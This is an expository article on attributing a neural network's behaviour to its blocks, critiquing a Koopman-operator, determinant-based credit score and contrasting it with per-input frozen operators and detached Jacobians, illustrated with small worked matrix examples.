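# Attributing a neural network's behaviour to its components by composing linear operators

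## Trained networks as chains of blocks, and the credit question

Component attribution is the branch of interpretability research that explains a neural network's behaviour by scoring the parts that produce it. A part may be a layer, a filter in an image model, or an attention head in a language model (a unit that moves information from one word's position to another's). Some methods replace each part with a matrix, multiply the matrices in the order in which the parts run, and compute the scores from the factors. These methods are appealing because matrix products are better understood than trained networks, but they are difficult to apply because the parts are not linear.

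### Layers and blocks

A layer takes a vector of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, giving $\sigma(Wx + b)$. The multiplication and addition form an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without $\sigma$, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single affine map. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

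A block is one layer, or several successive layers, treated as a single function with an input and an output. A network of $m$ blocks is then the composition

$$f = f_m \circ f_{m-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1 .$$

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Assignment for Trained Neural Networks Based on Koopman Operator Theory*, divide networks into blocks in this way and treat each block as a black box. An analyst can put the layers of interest in small blocks and group the rest together.

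A network can be divided into components in different ways, and a component's score depends on the division chosen, so a claim such as "the third block matters most" is meaningful only once the blocks have been defined. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that the components of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) might be whole attention blocks, single heads or individual parameters. In their experiments, a small image classifier has 2,306 components, one per convolutional filter, while a vision transformer has 82,944, one per row of a weight matrix.

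### The credit question

Liang and colleagues ask how much each block of a trained network contributes to what the whole network does. They ask because knowing which parts contribute most makes patching and verification easier. Patching a network means finding the smallest change to its parameters that gives it a property it lacks, and verification means proving that its behaviour stays within stated limits.

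The term "credit assignment" is older and usually refers to working out how to change a network so that it performs better. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, opens with two questions that he traces to Marvin Minsky. The first is which modifiable components of a learning system are responsible for its success or failure, and the second is which changes to them improve performance. In the next paragraph he equates credit assignment with finding good weights, and so treats the first question as part of the second. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, likewise treat a neuron's role in an outcome as information for adjusting the neuron. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, separates the two questions. He allows that one can ask which neurons contributed most to a decision at inference time, but considers credit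 assignment most useful for identifying the parameters that learning should update.

The standard method for the learning question is backpropagation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set it out in its now-familiar form. A forward pass computes the output $y$. For one example with a single output, the error is $E = \tfrac12 (y-d)^2$, where $d$ is the desired output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output down to the input to compute the derivative of $E$ with respect to every weight $w$. Each weight changes by $-\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size.

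Backpropagation does not settle the credit question for a trained network, as an example with two weights shows. Let $y = w_2 w_1 x$ with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and $x = 1$, so that $y = 6$. If the target is 7, the derivatives of the loss are $-3$ for $w_1$ and $-2$ for $w_2$, and both weights should grow. If the target is 6, the network has learned its task, so the error and both derivatives are zero. Backpropagation then assigns no credit to either weight, although setting either one to zero would reduce the output from 6 to 0. If credit is measured by that reduction, each weight is responsible for the entire output. Because the output is a product of the weights, these shares add up to 12, twice the actual output.

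Liang and colleagues also reject backpropagation. Their stronger objection is that its derivatives describe the final loss and not a block's part in the network's function, as the example shows. They also object that the chain rule involves only the stretch of network between a layer and the output, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula of Rumelhart and colleagues. In that formula, the derivative for a weight is an error signal from above multiplied by the activation of the unit below, which depends on everything earlier in the network. The chain rule can also start from the network's output, or any other measure of behaviour, instead of a loss. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists gradient-based methods as one of three families of component attribution, alongside methods that perturb components and methods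 that fit linear models of their effects.

### The tools, with small numbers

**Products.** If a first block acts as the matrix $K_1$ and a second as $K_2$, the pair acts as $K_2K_1$, with the earlier block on the right. The product of all the blocks' matrices is the composite operator. For instance,

$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2K_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

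The first block maps the vector $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, and the second maps that to $(3,1)$. The composite operator maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ in one step. The order of multiplication matters, since the top right entry is 2 in $K_1K_2$ but 1 in $K_2K_1$.

**Determinants and singular values.** The absolute value of a square matrix's determinant is the factor by which the matrix changes volume (in two dimensions, area). $K_1$ doubles areas and has determinant 2. $K_2$ slides the top of a square sideways without changing its area, and has determinant 1. Singular values give more detail. Every matrix amounts to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection, and the singular values are the stretch factors. For a square matrix, their product is the absolute determinant. A matrix that stretches one axis by 10 and shrinks the other to a tenth has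 singular values 10 and 0.1 and determinant 1, the same determinant as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Determinants multiply along a chain (here $1 \times 2 = 2$), but singular values generally do not. The largest singular value is 2 for $K_1$ and about 1.62 for $K_2$, but only about 2.29 for the product, because the direction one matrix stretches most need not be the one the next stretches most.

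**Least squares.** Suppose a block turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 5. No line $y = ax$ fits both pairs, so least squares uses the slope $a$ with the smallest sum of squared errors. This slope is the sum of each input times its output, divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which gives $(1\cdot2 + 2\cdot5)/(1+4) = 2.4$. It predicts 2.4 and 4.8, which are too high by 0.4 and too low by 0.2. If the inputs and outputs are vectors, we put them in the columns of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and a best matrix is $YX^{+}$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$. The pseudo-inverse is a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix and inverts only the non-zero singular values.

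**Jacobians.** The Jacobian of a block at a given input is the matrix of first derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Take a block that turns $(a,b)$ into $(ab,\,a)$. At the input $(2,3)$ the output is $(6,2)$ and the Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the outputs by 0.03 and 0.01, as the first column predicts. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, so multiplying it by the input need not give the output. Here, multiplying the Jacobian by the input $(2,3)$ gives $(12,2)$, but the output is $(6,2)$. Holding the factor $a$ in the product $ab$ at its current value of 2 gives a different matrix, which does map $(2,3)$ to $(6,2)$. The Jacobian of a chain is the product of its blocks' Jacobians, each taken at the input that block receives.

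Many networks use residual connections, which add a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input, so $x$ becomes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ is linear with matrix $A$, the whole block has matrix $I + A$. Suppose the input is 1, the first block adds half of the value it receives, and the second adds all of the value it receives. The value goes from 1 to 1.5 to 3. Of the final 3, 1 comes from the input, 0.5 from the first block, and 1.5 from the second.

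Ablating a block means setting its output to zero (or to some other baseline value) and running the rest of the network again. If we set the first block's output to zero, the second block receives 1 instead of 1.5, and the final value is 2. The first block added only 0.5, but removing it lowers the final value by 1 because the second block also adds 0.5 less when its input is smaller. From here on, *contribution* means the share of an output that a decomposition assigns to a component in the computation that took place (0.5 here), and *causal effect* means the change in the output when someone alters the component and runs the rest again (1 here).

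This gap appears in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which scores components of language models by what they write directly to the output, acknowledges that its ranking omits any component that acts only through later ones, however much the prediction depends on it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites earlier findings that removing a sizeable fraction of a transformer's attention heads may leave its task performance intact, so a head can write to the output and still be dispensable. Shah and colleagues note that zeroing a component pushes the network's activations away from their usual values rather than removing the component from the computation. Researchers still use ablation to judge other methods' scores by how well they agree with causal effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, ablates or restores heads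 and neurons in order of score, starting with the highest, and tracks the model's confidence in its prediction.

### One unit, one slope or two

Even a single ReLU unit involves the choice between one matrix for all inputs and one matrix per input. If the unit receives $-1$ and $1$ equally often, its outputs are 0 and 1, and the best single slope without an intercept is $(-1\cdot0 + 1\cdot1)/(1+1) = 0.5$. That slope predicts $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which misses both outputs by 0.5.

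Adding an intercept fixes this, since the line $0.5x + 0.5$ passes through both points exactly. In matrix form, the intercept requires one extra coordinate that always equals 1, which is how Rumelhart and colleagues treat a bias as another weight. The regression that Liang and colleagues describe uses the raw inputs and outputs, without this coordinate. The exact fit means little, because some line passes through any two points with different inputs. The line doesn't match the unit at other inputs. At 3 the unit gives 3 and the line gives 2, while at 0 the unit gives 0 and the line gives 0.5. If we add 0 to the inputs and make all three equally frequent, the best line has slope 0.5 and intercept one third, and it misses every point.

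The alternative is to treat each input separately. The unit's slope is 0 at $-1$ and 1 at $1$, and each slope gives the exact output without an intercept, but neither describes the unit in general. The average of the two slopes is 0.5, which matches the fitted slope only because the inputs are equally far from zero. With inputs $-1$ and $3$, the average is still 0.5 but the fitted slope rises to 0.9, because least squares gives more weight to inputs farther from zero.

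A fitted slope can do even worse when a block has two units. Suppose one unit computes the ReLU of $x$, the other computes the ReLU of $-x$, and the block adds the results to get the absolute value of $x$. The block outputs 2 for both $-2$ and $2$, so the best single slope without an intercept is 0, the same matrix as for a block that always outputs 0. The slope is $-1$ at the first input and $1$ at the second.

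Whole ReLU networks behave in the same way. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) writes out the case of one hidden layer. For a given input, a mask of ones and zeros records which units are on and which are off. Applying the ReLU is then the same as multiplying by the mask, so all inputs with the same mask go through the same affine function. *REALM* (2026) describes the general case, in which the on-off pattern across all the layers defines a cell, a region of the input space with flat sides, and the network is a single affine map inside it. So "one matrix per input" means one matrix (and one constant) per cell, but the number of cells can grow rapidly with depth. *REALM* therefore merges cells into a few regimes on which the network is approximately affine.

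Researchers have answered the credit question in three ways. Liang and colleagues fit one matrix per block, use it for all inputs and score the block by its determinant. Others, working mostly on transformers, derive an exact matrix for each input by holding the nonlinear factors at the values they took on that input. Shah and colleagues change components and measure the effect. Their model is also linear, but in which components are switched off rather than in the network's input. These approaches disagree mainly about how much error linearity introduces when the blocks are not linear, whether a score computed from one factor measures that factor's share of a product, and whether linear contributions predict what the network will do once a component is gone.

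## One fitted matrix per block, scored by its determinant

Liang and colleagues developed their score largely to help people decide where to repair a network. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that includes five of the same researchers, explains why the location matters. An engineer can retrain a faulty network on corrected examples, but retraining is expensive, the original training data may be unavailable, and updating every parameter can introduce new faults. The engineer can instead adjust a small set of parameters, but then has to choose which ones. A reliable ranking of blocks would show where to start. The paper's test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that recommend turns to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions. Earlier verification work found that 35 of the 45 violate at least one safety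 property.

Researchers could already judge the layers of a trained network by looking at feature maps, which are pictures of a layer's outputs. Liang and colleagues object that feature maps are mostly useful for image models, come with no formal guarantee, and become unreadable after the first layer or so. Their score avoids these problems. It requires only the inputs and outputs of each block, so a block may contain any activation function and any number of layers. Each block gets a single score, not one per image, and that score is the factor by which the block's matrix changes volume.

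### Koopman operators and linear regression

The matrices come from a theory of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a rule $\varphi$ that moves a state one step forward, so that $z_{t+1} = \varphi(z_t)$. An observable is any function $g$ of the state, such as the temperature at one point in a fluid. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns each observable into its value one step later:

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(z) = g(\varphi(z)).$$

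This operator is linear even when $\varphi$ is not. Naiman and Azencot (2023) prove this in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* by showing that advancing $\alpha f + \beta g$ by one step gives the same result as advancing $f$ and $g$ separately and then adding them with the same weights. The drawback is that $\mathcal{K}$ acts on a space of functions, which usually has infinitely many dimensions.

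Sometimes a few observables are enough. Take the rule that sends $(a, b)$ to $(a/2,\; b + a^2)$. It is nonlinear because of the square, and no $2\times2$ matrix acting on $a$ and $b$ reproduces it for every state. If we also track $a^2$, however, a single matrix does the job:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\a^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a/2\\b+a^2\\a^2/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

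The state $(2,1)$ becomes $(2,1,4)$ with the extra observable, and the matrix sends it to $(1,5,1)$, which is correct.

For most systems nobody knows such a convenient set of observables, so researchers estimate a finite matrix from data. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) does this from snapshots of the system at successive steps. Extended DMD first applies a chosen list of functions to each snapshot, such as powers and products of its entries. *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation* (2026) notes that this method only approximates functions that the list cannot express exactly.

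Liang and colleagues use plain DMD, and their only observable is the state itself. With that choice, DMD looks for the matrix $K$ that makes $Kx_t$ as close as possible to $x_{t+1}$ over all the snapshots. If the earlier states form the columns of $X$ and the later ones the columns of $Y$, the answer is

$$K = YX^{+}.$$

This is ordinary linear regression without an intercept, the same calculation that gave the fitted slopes in the ReLU examples. In Koopman theory, an exact linear description exists on a rich enough space of observables, but that is no reason to expect a matrix acting on the raw state to be accurate. This method's $K$ is best thought of as a *fitted operator*, one matrix per block that is estimated by least squares and used for all inputs.

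Other researchers who apply Koopman methods to networks have had better reason to expect a linear fit to work. *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2021) also uses the state itself as the observable, but its state is the list of a network's parameters during training. Training tends to settle near a fixed point, and by the Hartman–Grobman theorem, many nonlinear systems behave like linear ones near such points. There is no particular reason to expect a block of a trained network to operate near a fixed point.

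Naiman and Azencot study recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state with the same function at each step. The states therefore form a real trajectory, and one matrix can describe all of it. In a network that classifies film reviews, they found four eigenvalues with absolute value above 0.99. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix rescales one of its special directions, the eigenvectors, so these four directions carry information across long stretches of text. Two respond to positive words and two to negative words. Naiman and Azencot interpret eigenvectors individually and do not use the determinant.

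In a network without recurrence, each block runs once per input and produces no trajectory. Liang and colleagues have to create one.

### From a block to a matrix

The procedure starts with the division into blocks, which an analyst can refine in later rounds.

**Alignment.** To get a trajectory, Liang and colleagues feed a block its own output repeatedly, which is possible only if the output has as many entries as the input. Suppose the block takes $m$ numbers and returns $n$. They attach an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ to the end of the block, which converts the $n$ outputs into $m$ numbers, and later undo its effect with an $n \times m$ matrix $B$. Ideally $BA$ would be the identity matrix $I_n$. They prove that if $B$ has the highest possible rank and $A$ is its pseudo-inverse $B^{+}$, then

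$$\lVert BA - I_n \rVert_F = \sqrt{\max(n-m,\,0)},$$

and that no other choice does better. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If the block narrows or keeps its size, $m$ dimensions are enough to hold all $n$ numbers, and the error is zero. If the block widens, $BA$ passes through only $m$ dimensions, so it preserves $m$ directions and deletes the other $n-m$, each of which adds 1 to the squared error. The paper therefore recommends choosing blocks that do not widen. One of its test networks has layers of 81, 128, 64, 24 and 10 units. The first block widens from 81 to 128, so $BA$ deletes 47 of the 128 output directions and the error is $\sqrt{47}$, or about 6.9.

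$B$ determines which directions disappear, and Liang and colleagues draw the alignment matrices at random. For example, suppose a block turns the number $x$ into the pair $(x, 2x)$, so its true matrix is the column $(1,2)$. If $B$ is the column $(1,2)$, the procedure recovers the true matrix. If $B$ is $(1,1)$, it recovers $(1.5, 1.5)$. If $B$ is $(2,-1)$, it recovers $(0,0)$, and the block appears to do nothing. The error in the theorem is 1 in all three cases, the minimum for a block that goes from one dimension to two. The theorem limits how far $BA$ is from the identity, but not how much of this particular block's output is lost.

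Liang and colleagues run an input $y(0)$ through the aligned block to get $y(1)$, feed that back in to get $y(2)$, and continue to $y(2d)$, where $d$ is the width of the block's narrowest layer. They take the number of snapshots, $2d+1$, from embedding theorems by Whitney and Takens. Takens's theorem does not guarantee that the fitted matrix will be accurate, because it concerns vectors made by stacking successive measurements. Under suitable conditions, a stack of $2d+1$ measurements is enough to tell apart the states of a $d$-dimensional system. Liang and colleagues instead use each snapshot as a separate data point in the regression.

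By contrast, in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) stack several successive states into one longer vector, a technique known as delay coordinates. Their matrix acts on this vector, which gives the regression more observables.

There can also be too few snapshots. For the last block of the test network, which goes from 24 units to 10, $d$ is 10 and each starting input yields 20 pairs. After the first step, every snapshot lies in the 10-dimensional space that $A$ can reach. Each new starting input adds at most one direction outside that space, so determining a $24\times24$ matrix takes at least 14 starting inputs. With fewer, the pseudo-inverse sets the effect of the missing directions to zero. The paper uses a batch of inputs but doesn't give its size.

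A more basic difficulty is that repeated feeding fits the block on inputs it may never receive inside the network. A block normally receives the previous block's outputs, but here, after the first step, it receives its own outputs, mixed by a random matrix $A$ if the sizes differ. ReLU layers pass only zeros and positive numbers to the next layer, but a random $A$ can produce negative ones. For the last block, each starting input gives 20 pairs, and only one of them involves an input that the network produced.

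Suppose, for instance, that a block computes the ReLU of $2x+1$ and that in the network it only ever receives the value 1. It then always outputs 3, and a slope of 3 describes it perfectly. With $d=1$, the procedure generates the snapshots 1, 3 and 7. The regression now has to fit the pair $(3,7)$ as well as $(1,3)$, and the slope becomes

$$\frac{1\cdot3+3\cdot7}{1^2+3^2}=2.4.$$

The extra pair has made the fit worse on the only input that matters.

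Liang and colleagues defend the extra snapshots by arguing that a trained block is a fixed mapping, so more input–output pairs should characterise it better. That would be true of a linear block, for which any sufficiently varied set of pairs gives the same matrix, but the best matrix for a nonlinear block depends on the inputs. Aswani and colleagues address the shortage of snapshots by freezing the network, inserting ten extra layers before the layer of interest, and training only those so that the final result stays nearly the same. The trajectory then runs from the layer's real input to a close match for its real output. If the output is shorter than the input, they pad it with the constant $-1$ instead of using a random matrix.

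**Fit and product.** DMD gives a matrix $\tilde K_i$ for the aligned block. Because the alignment matrix comes last in that block, $\tilde K_i$ stands for $AK_i$, and multiplying by $B$ gives an estimate of $K_i$ itself:

$$K_i \approx BAK_i = B\tilde K_i.$$

Multiplying the estimates for all the blocks gives the composite operator $K = K_m K_{m-1}\cdots K_1$, which approximates the whole network as $y \approx Kx$.

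### From a matrix to a credit score

Liang and colleagues next ask how much the product $K$ changes when one factor changes. Assume that all the matrices are $n \times n$, and group the factors on either side of block $i$:

$$K = L\,K_i\,R,\qquad L = K_m\cdots K_{i+1},\qquad R = K_{i-1}\cdots K_1 .$$

If block $i$ is the first or the last, the missing group is the identity matrix.

Every entry of $K$ is a linear function of the entries of $K_i$. To write this as one matrix, list the entries of $K_i$ row by row in a vector of length $n^2$, and do the same with $K$. The matrix that converts one list into the other is the Kronecker product $L \otimes R^{\mathsf T}$, which replaces each entry of $L$ by that entry times the whole of $R^{\mathsf T}$ (the transpose of $R$, with rows and columns exchanged). This $n^2 \times n^2$ matrix is the derivative $\partial K/\partial K_i$. The determinant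 of a Kronecker product of two $n\times n$ matrices is the product of their determinants, each raised to the power $n$. Since the determinants of $L$ and $R$ are themselves products, the result is

$$\left|\det \frac{\partial K}{\partial K_i}\right| = |\det L|^n\,|\det R|^n = \prod_{s\neq i} |\det K_s|^n .$$

Liang and colleagues name this quantity the block sensitivity.

Take two blocks with determinants 3 and 0.5:

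$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2K_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first block, the derivative is $K_2\otimes I$. If the entries of $K_1$ are $p,q,r,s$, read row by row, then the entries of the product are $p+r$, $q+s$, $0.5r$ and $0.5s$, so

$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial K_1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&0.5&0\\0&0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

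Its determinant is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, which is the first block's sensitivity. The second block's derivative is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1, 3 and 1, so its determinant, and the block's sensitivity, is $3^2 = 9$.

A block's sensitivity depends only on the other blocks' matrices. When no determinant is zero, it equals $(|\det K| / |\det K_i|)^n$, so the block with the largest $|\det K_i|$ has the smallest sensitivity. Liang and colleagues interpret high sensitivity as a sign that a block is strongly affected by the others, and they take credit to be inversely proportional to sensitivity. From this they define a block's credit as $|\det K_i|$. In the example, the credits are 3 and 0.5.

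The algebra behind the sensitivity formula is sound for square matrices, but the step from sensitivity to credit has two weak points. One is that the paper treats the ratio of sensitivities as proportional to the ratio of determinants, dropping the power $n$. The ratio of the two sensitivities is $0.25/9 = 1/36$, which is the square of the ratio of the determinants, $0.5/3 = 1/6$. If credit were the inverse of sensitivity, the first block would have 36 times the credit of the second, not 6 times. Dropping the power doesn't change the ranking, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power keeps them in order, but it does change the relative sizes. For blocks 100 units wide, determinants that differ by 10% correspond to sensitivities that differ by a factor of about 13,800.

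The inversion itself matters more, because it sets the direction of the whole ranking. The paper appeals to backpropagation to support its claim that credit is inversely proportional to sensitivity, but does not derive it. Someone could just as well argue that a block deserves more credit if changing it has a larger effect on the product, which would rank the second block first.

The determinant has a better justification that does not involve sensitivity. For square matrices, $|\det K|$ is the product of the $|\det K_i|$. In the example, the first block triples areas and the second halves them, so together they multiply areas by 1.5. After taking logarithms, the blocks' scores add up to the score of the whole. The scores also stay consistent when two consecutive blocks are merged, because the determinant of the merged block is the product of theirs. This makes the determinant well suited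 to accounting for how a chain of square matrices changes volume, although a change in volume may not be what matters to a classifier.

According to the paper, a block's position doesn't affect its sensitivity once its matrix is known. Swapping two matrices in the chain leaves both their scores unchanged, although it usually changes the composite operator.

Real networks rarely have layers of equal width, so Liang and colleagues extend the definition to non-square matrices. For a matrix $M$ with more rows than columns they use $\sqrt{\det(M^{\mathsf T}M)}$, and for one with more columns than rows $\sqrt{\det(MM^{\mathsf T})}$. For a single column, the first formula gives its length. If a determinant is zero, meaning the matrix flattens some direction completely, they use the product of the non-zero eigenvalues instead. As a shortcut, they also suggest reducing all the layers to the same number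 of dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. These extensions make it possible to score ordinary networks, but the determinant of a product no longer always equals the product of the determinants. The row $(1,0)$ and the column $(0,1)$ each have a generalised determinant of 1, yet the row times the column is 0.

### The experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In the first experiment, they used LeNet-5, an early network for digit recognition, and treated each layer as a block. LeNet-5 has convolution layers, which slide small filters across the image, pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values, and dense layers, in which every unit receives every input. They ran the fitting procedure ten times, with new random alignment matrices each time, and computed the credits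 from the average of the fitted matrices. Convolution layers had the highest credits, followed by dense layers and then pooling layers. They also scored the individual filters in the two convolution layers.

The paper describes the ranking of the layers as consistent with human intuition and with the design of LeNet-5. This agreement is weak evidence, because the low score for pooling may follow from arithmetic alone. A pooling layer that averages separate groups of four values has a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all ½. With $n$ outputs, its generalised determinant is $(1/2)^n$, whether or not the network has learned anything.

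Averaging over the random matrices also shrinks the fitted matrix of a block that outputs more values than it receives. For the block that turns $x$ into $(x,2x)$, the average over many draws tends to $(0.5, 1)$ if the draws favour no direction, which is the right direction but half the right length. A linear block that widens from 81 to 128 would shrink to 81/128 of its true matrix, or about 63%, and because its determinant is a product over 81 directions, the determinant would fall by a factor of about $10^{16}$. The scores of widening and narrowing layers are therefore not directly comparable. This effect can't explain why the convolution layers came first, since such layers often widen, which would lower their scores. The paper does not report how much the scores varied between the ten runs.

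The paper does not report the scores either. It includes a bar chart, but describes the bar lengths as only an abstract illustration after processing, with close values given the same rank. Readers can see the order of the layers but not whether the top-ranked layer is ahead of the next by 5% or by a factor of a million.

The second experiment concerns the composite operator. If $y \approx Kx$, the entry of $K$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of input $j$ in output $i$, which in an image classifier is the weight of one pixel in the score for one digit. The network had layers of 81, 128, 64, 24 and 10 units, the images were reduced from $28\times28$ to $9\times9$ pixels, and the results were again averaged over ten runs. The paper reports that when the weights were displayed as pictures, the important pixels matched the ones a person would pick out. It presents this as support for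 the linear approximation, and so for the credits that depend on it.

They introduced this second test because the feature maps could not confirm LeNet-5's filter scores. But the second network is fully connected and has no filters. The pictures also come from the product $K$, and many different sets of factors have the same product, so even a perfect $K$ would not determine how to divide the credit among the blocks.

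Liang and colleagues left out three checks. They did not ablate any blocks to see whether removing one with high credit does more damage than removing one with low credit, or compare their ranking with another method's. They also did not report the error of the fitted matrices or how often $Kx$ gives the right digit, although they had what they needed to calculate both. Others have since measured the accuracy of fitted matrices in similar networks, with mixed results.

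The authors don't compare their method with backpropagation because of their objections to it. Those objections don't apply to ablation, which changes a block directly and requires no derivatives. They list tests in practical applications and better metrics as future work.

### Later work

The method has had little visible follow-up. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and as a three-page letter in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in 2024. The journal's page for the letter shows 1,267 accesses and no citations. Such counters can miss citations, but the closest later work, by Aswani and colleagues, does not cite Liang and colleagues either. Aswani and colleagues fit linear operators to individual layers of trained networks and describe their work as the first to do so with Koopman theory and delay coordinates. To judge a layer, they replace it with its linear substitute rather than use a determinant,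 and they suggest that a larger drop in accuracy indicates a more complex layer.

Other researchers have continued to fit Koopman matrices to trained networks for different purposes. In *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) asked how much of a network's nonlinearity is essential. They used extended DMD, which fits a matrix that acts on nonlinear functions of the state as well as the state itself, and replaced all the nonlinear middle layers with that one matrix. In their tests, the classifiers remained accurate enough even after they removed most of the matrix's entries. Because one matrix replaces all the middle layers, this approach can't compare them. *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation* also uses extended DMD to replace intermediate layers.

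BIRDNN, a repair method by members of the original team, chooses which neurons to change without any fitted matrices. It runs the network on inputs that lead to wrong outputs and on inputs that lead to right ones, adds up the differences in each neuron's activation, and selects the neurons with the largest totals. A search procedure then adjusts the weights of those neurons. Liang and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu networks, changing ten neurons in each. The repaired networks satisfied the safety properties on all the test samples that had violated them, with no loss on the samples that were already correct. Finding the neurons took less than a tenth of a second per network, compared with 36 to 41 seconds for CARE, which locates them by causal analysis. BIRDNN selects neurons for their part in a particular fault, which is what an engineer needs to locate when patching a network. Block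 credit ranks blocks by their part in everything the network does, so the two scores could disagree without either being wrong.

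## One exact matrix per input, obtained by freezing the nonlinear parts

A regression fits one operator to many inputs, so the operator can be wrong on every one of them. In many networks, we can instead derive an exact matrix for each input from the weights and the intermediate values computed on that input. We build this matrix from the blocks' *frozen operators*. A block's frozen operator is the matrix the block becomes when its nonlinear factors are held at their values on that input.

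ReLU networks without biases are the simplest case, because multiplying their ordinary Jacobian at an input by that input gives the exact output. Arcadia Science (2025) traces this observation to earlier work on an "extended data Jacobian matrix". If the input doubles, every ReLU stays on or off as before, so the output doubles too. For any function that scales in this way, the Jacobian $J(x)$ satisfies $J(x)\,x = f(x)$. Biases break the scaling. The block that computes the ReLU of $2x+1$ outputs 3 at $x=1$, but multiplying its slope of 2 by the input gives only 2, which leaves out the bias of 1.

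Language models do not scale like this even without biases. Their activation functions are smooth curves, their normalisation layers divide by a quantity that depends on the input, and their attention weights change with every sentence. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) handles all three by writing each operation as $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the input $x$. The operation becomes linear when $A(x)$ is held fixed at its value for the current input.

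### What to freeze

Take the activation function Swish, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = x\,s(x), \qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

At $x=1$, the factor $s(x)$ and the output are both 0.731. The derivative there is $s + x\,s(1-s) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928$, which is larger because raising $x$ also raises the factor. Freezing the factor at 0.731 and multiplying it by the input gives the output, whereas multiplying the derivative by the input gives 0.928. At $x=2$, the factor rises to 0.881 and the output to 1.762, but the factor frozen at $x=1$ would give 1.462. GELU, the activation in Google's Gemma 3 models, is also $x$ times a smooth factor, and Golden freezes it in the same way.

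Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. We divide by the vector's length here, which differs only by a constant factor and makes the arithmetic easier. The vector $(3,4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we freeze the 5, the layer is the matrix with $\tfrac15$ on the diagonal, which gives the right output. The ordinary Jacobian instead maps $(3,4)$ to $(0,0)$, because multiplying the layer's input by a positive number doesn't change its output.

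An attention head computes a weight for each word in the text so far and outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one derived from each word. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose two words have values 4 and 8 and weights 0.75 and 0.25. The output is $0.75\cdot4 + 0.25\cdot8 = 5$. With the weights frozen, the output is linear in the values, and the words contribute 3 and 2. The model also computes the weights from the words, using separate query and key matrices, but the decomposition attributes none of the output to those computations because it treats the weights as given.

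Each layer of a transformer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. In current models it usually has two branches, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* calls the gating and value pathways. Each branch multiplies the input by its own trained matrix. The gating branch then applies Swish, the layer multiplies the two results entry by entry, and a third matrix produces the output. Golden freezes the gating branch, so the path through the value branch is linear.

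### The detached Jacobian

To get the matrix for a whole model, Golden runs the model normally but marks the frozen terms so that automatic differentiation treats them as constants. The output stays the same and only the derivatives change. He names the result the detached Jacobian, $J^{+}$. It consists of one matrix per input token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If $x_i$ is the vector the model assigns to token $i$ and $y$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, then

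$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i ,$$

and each term in the sum is one token's contribution to the prediction.

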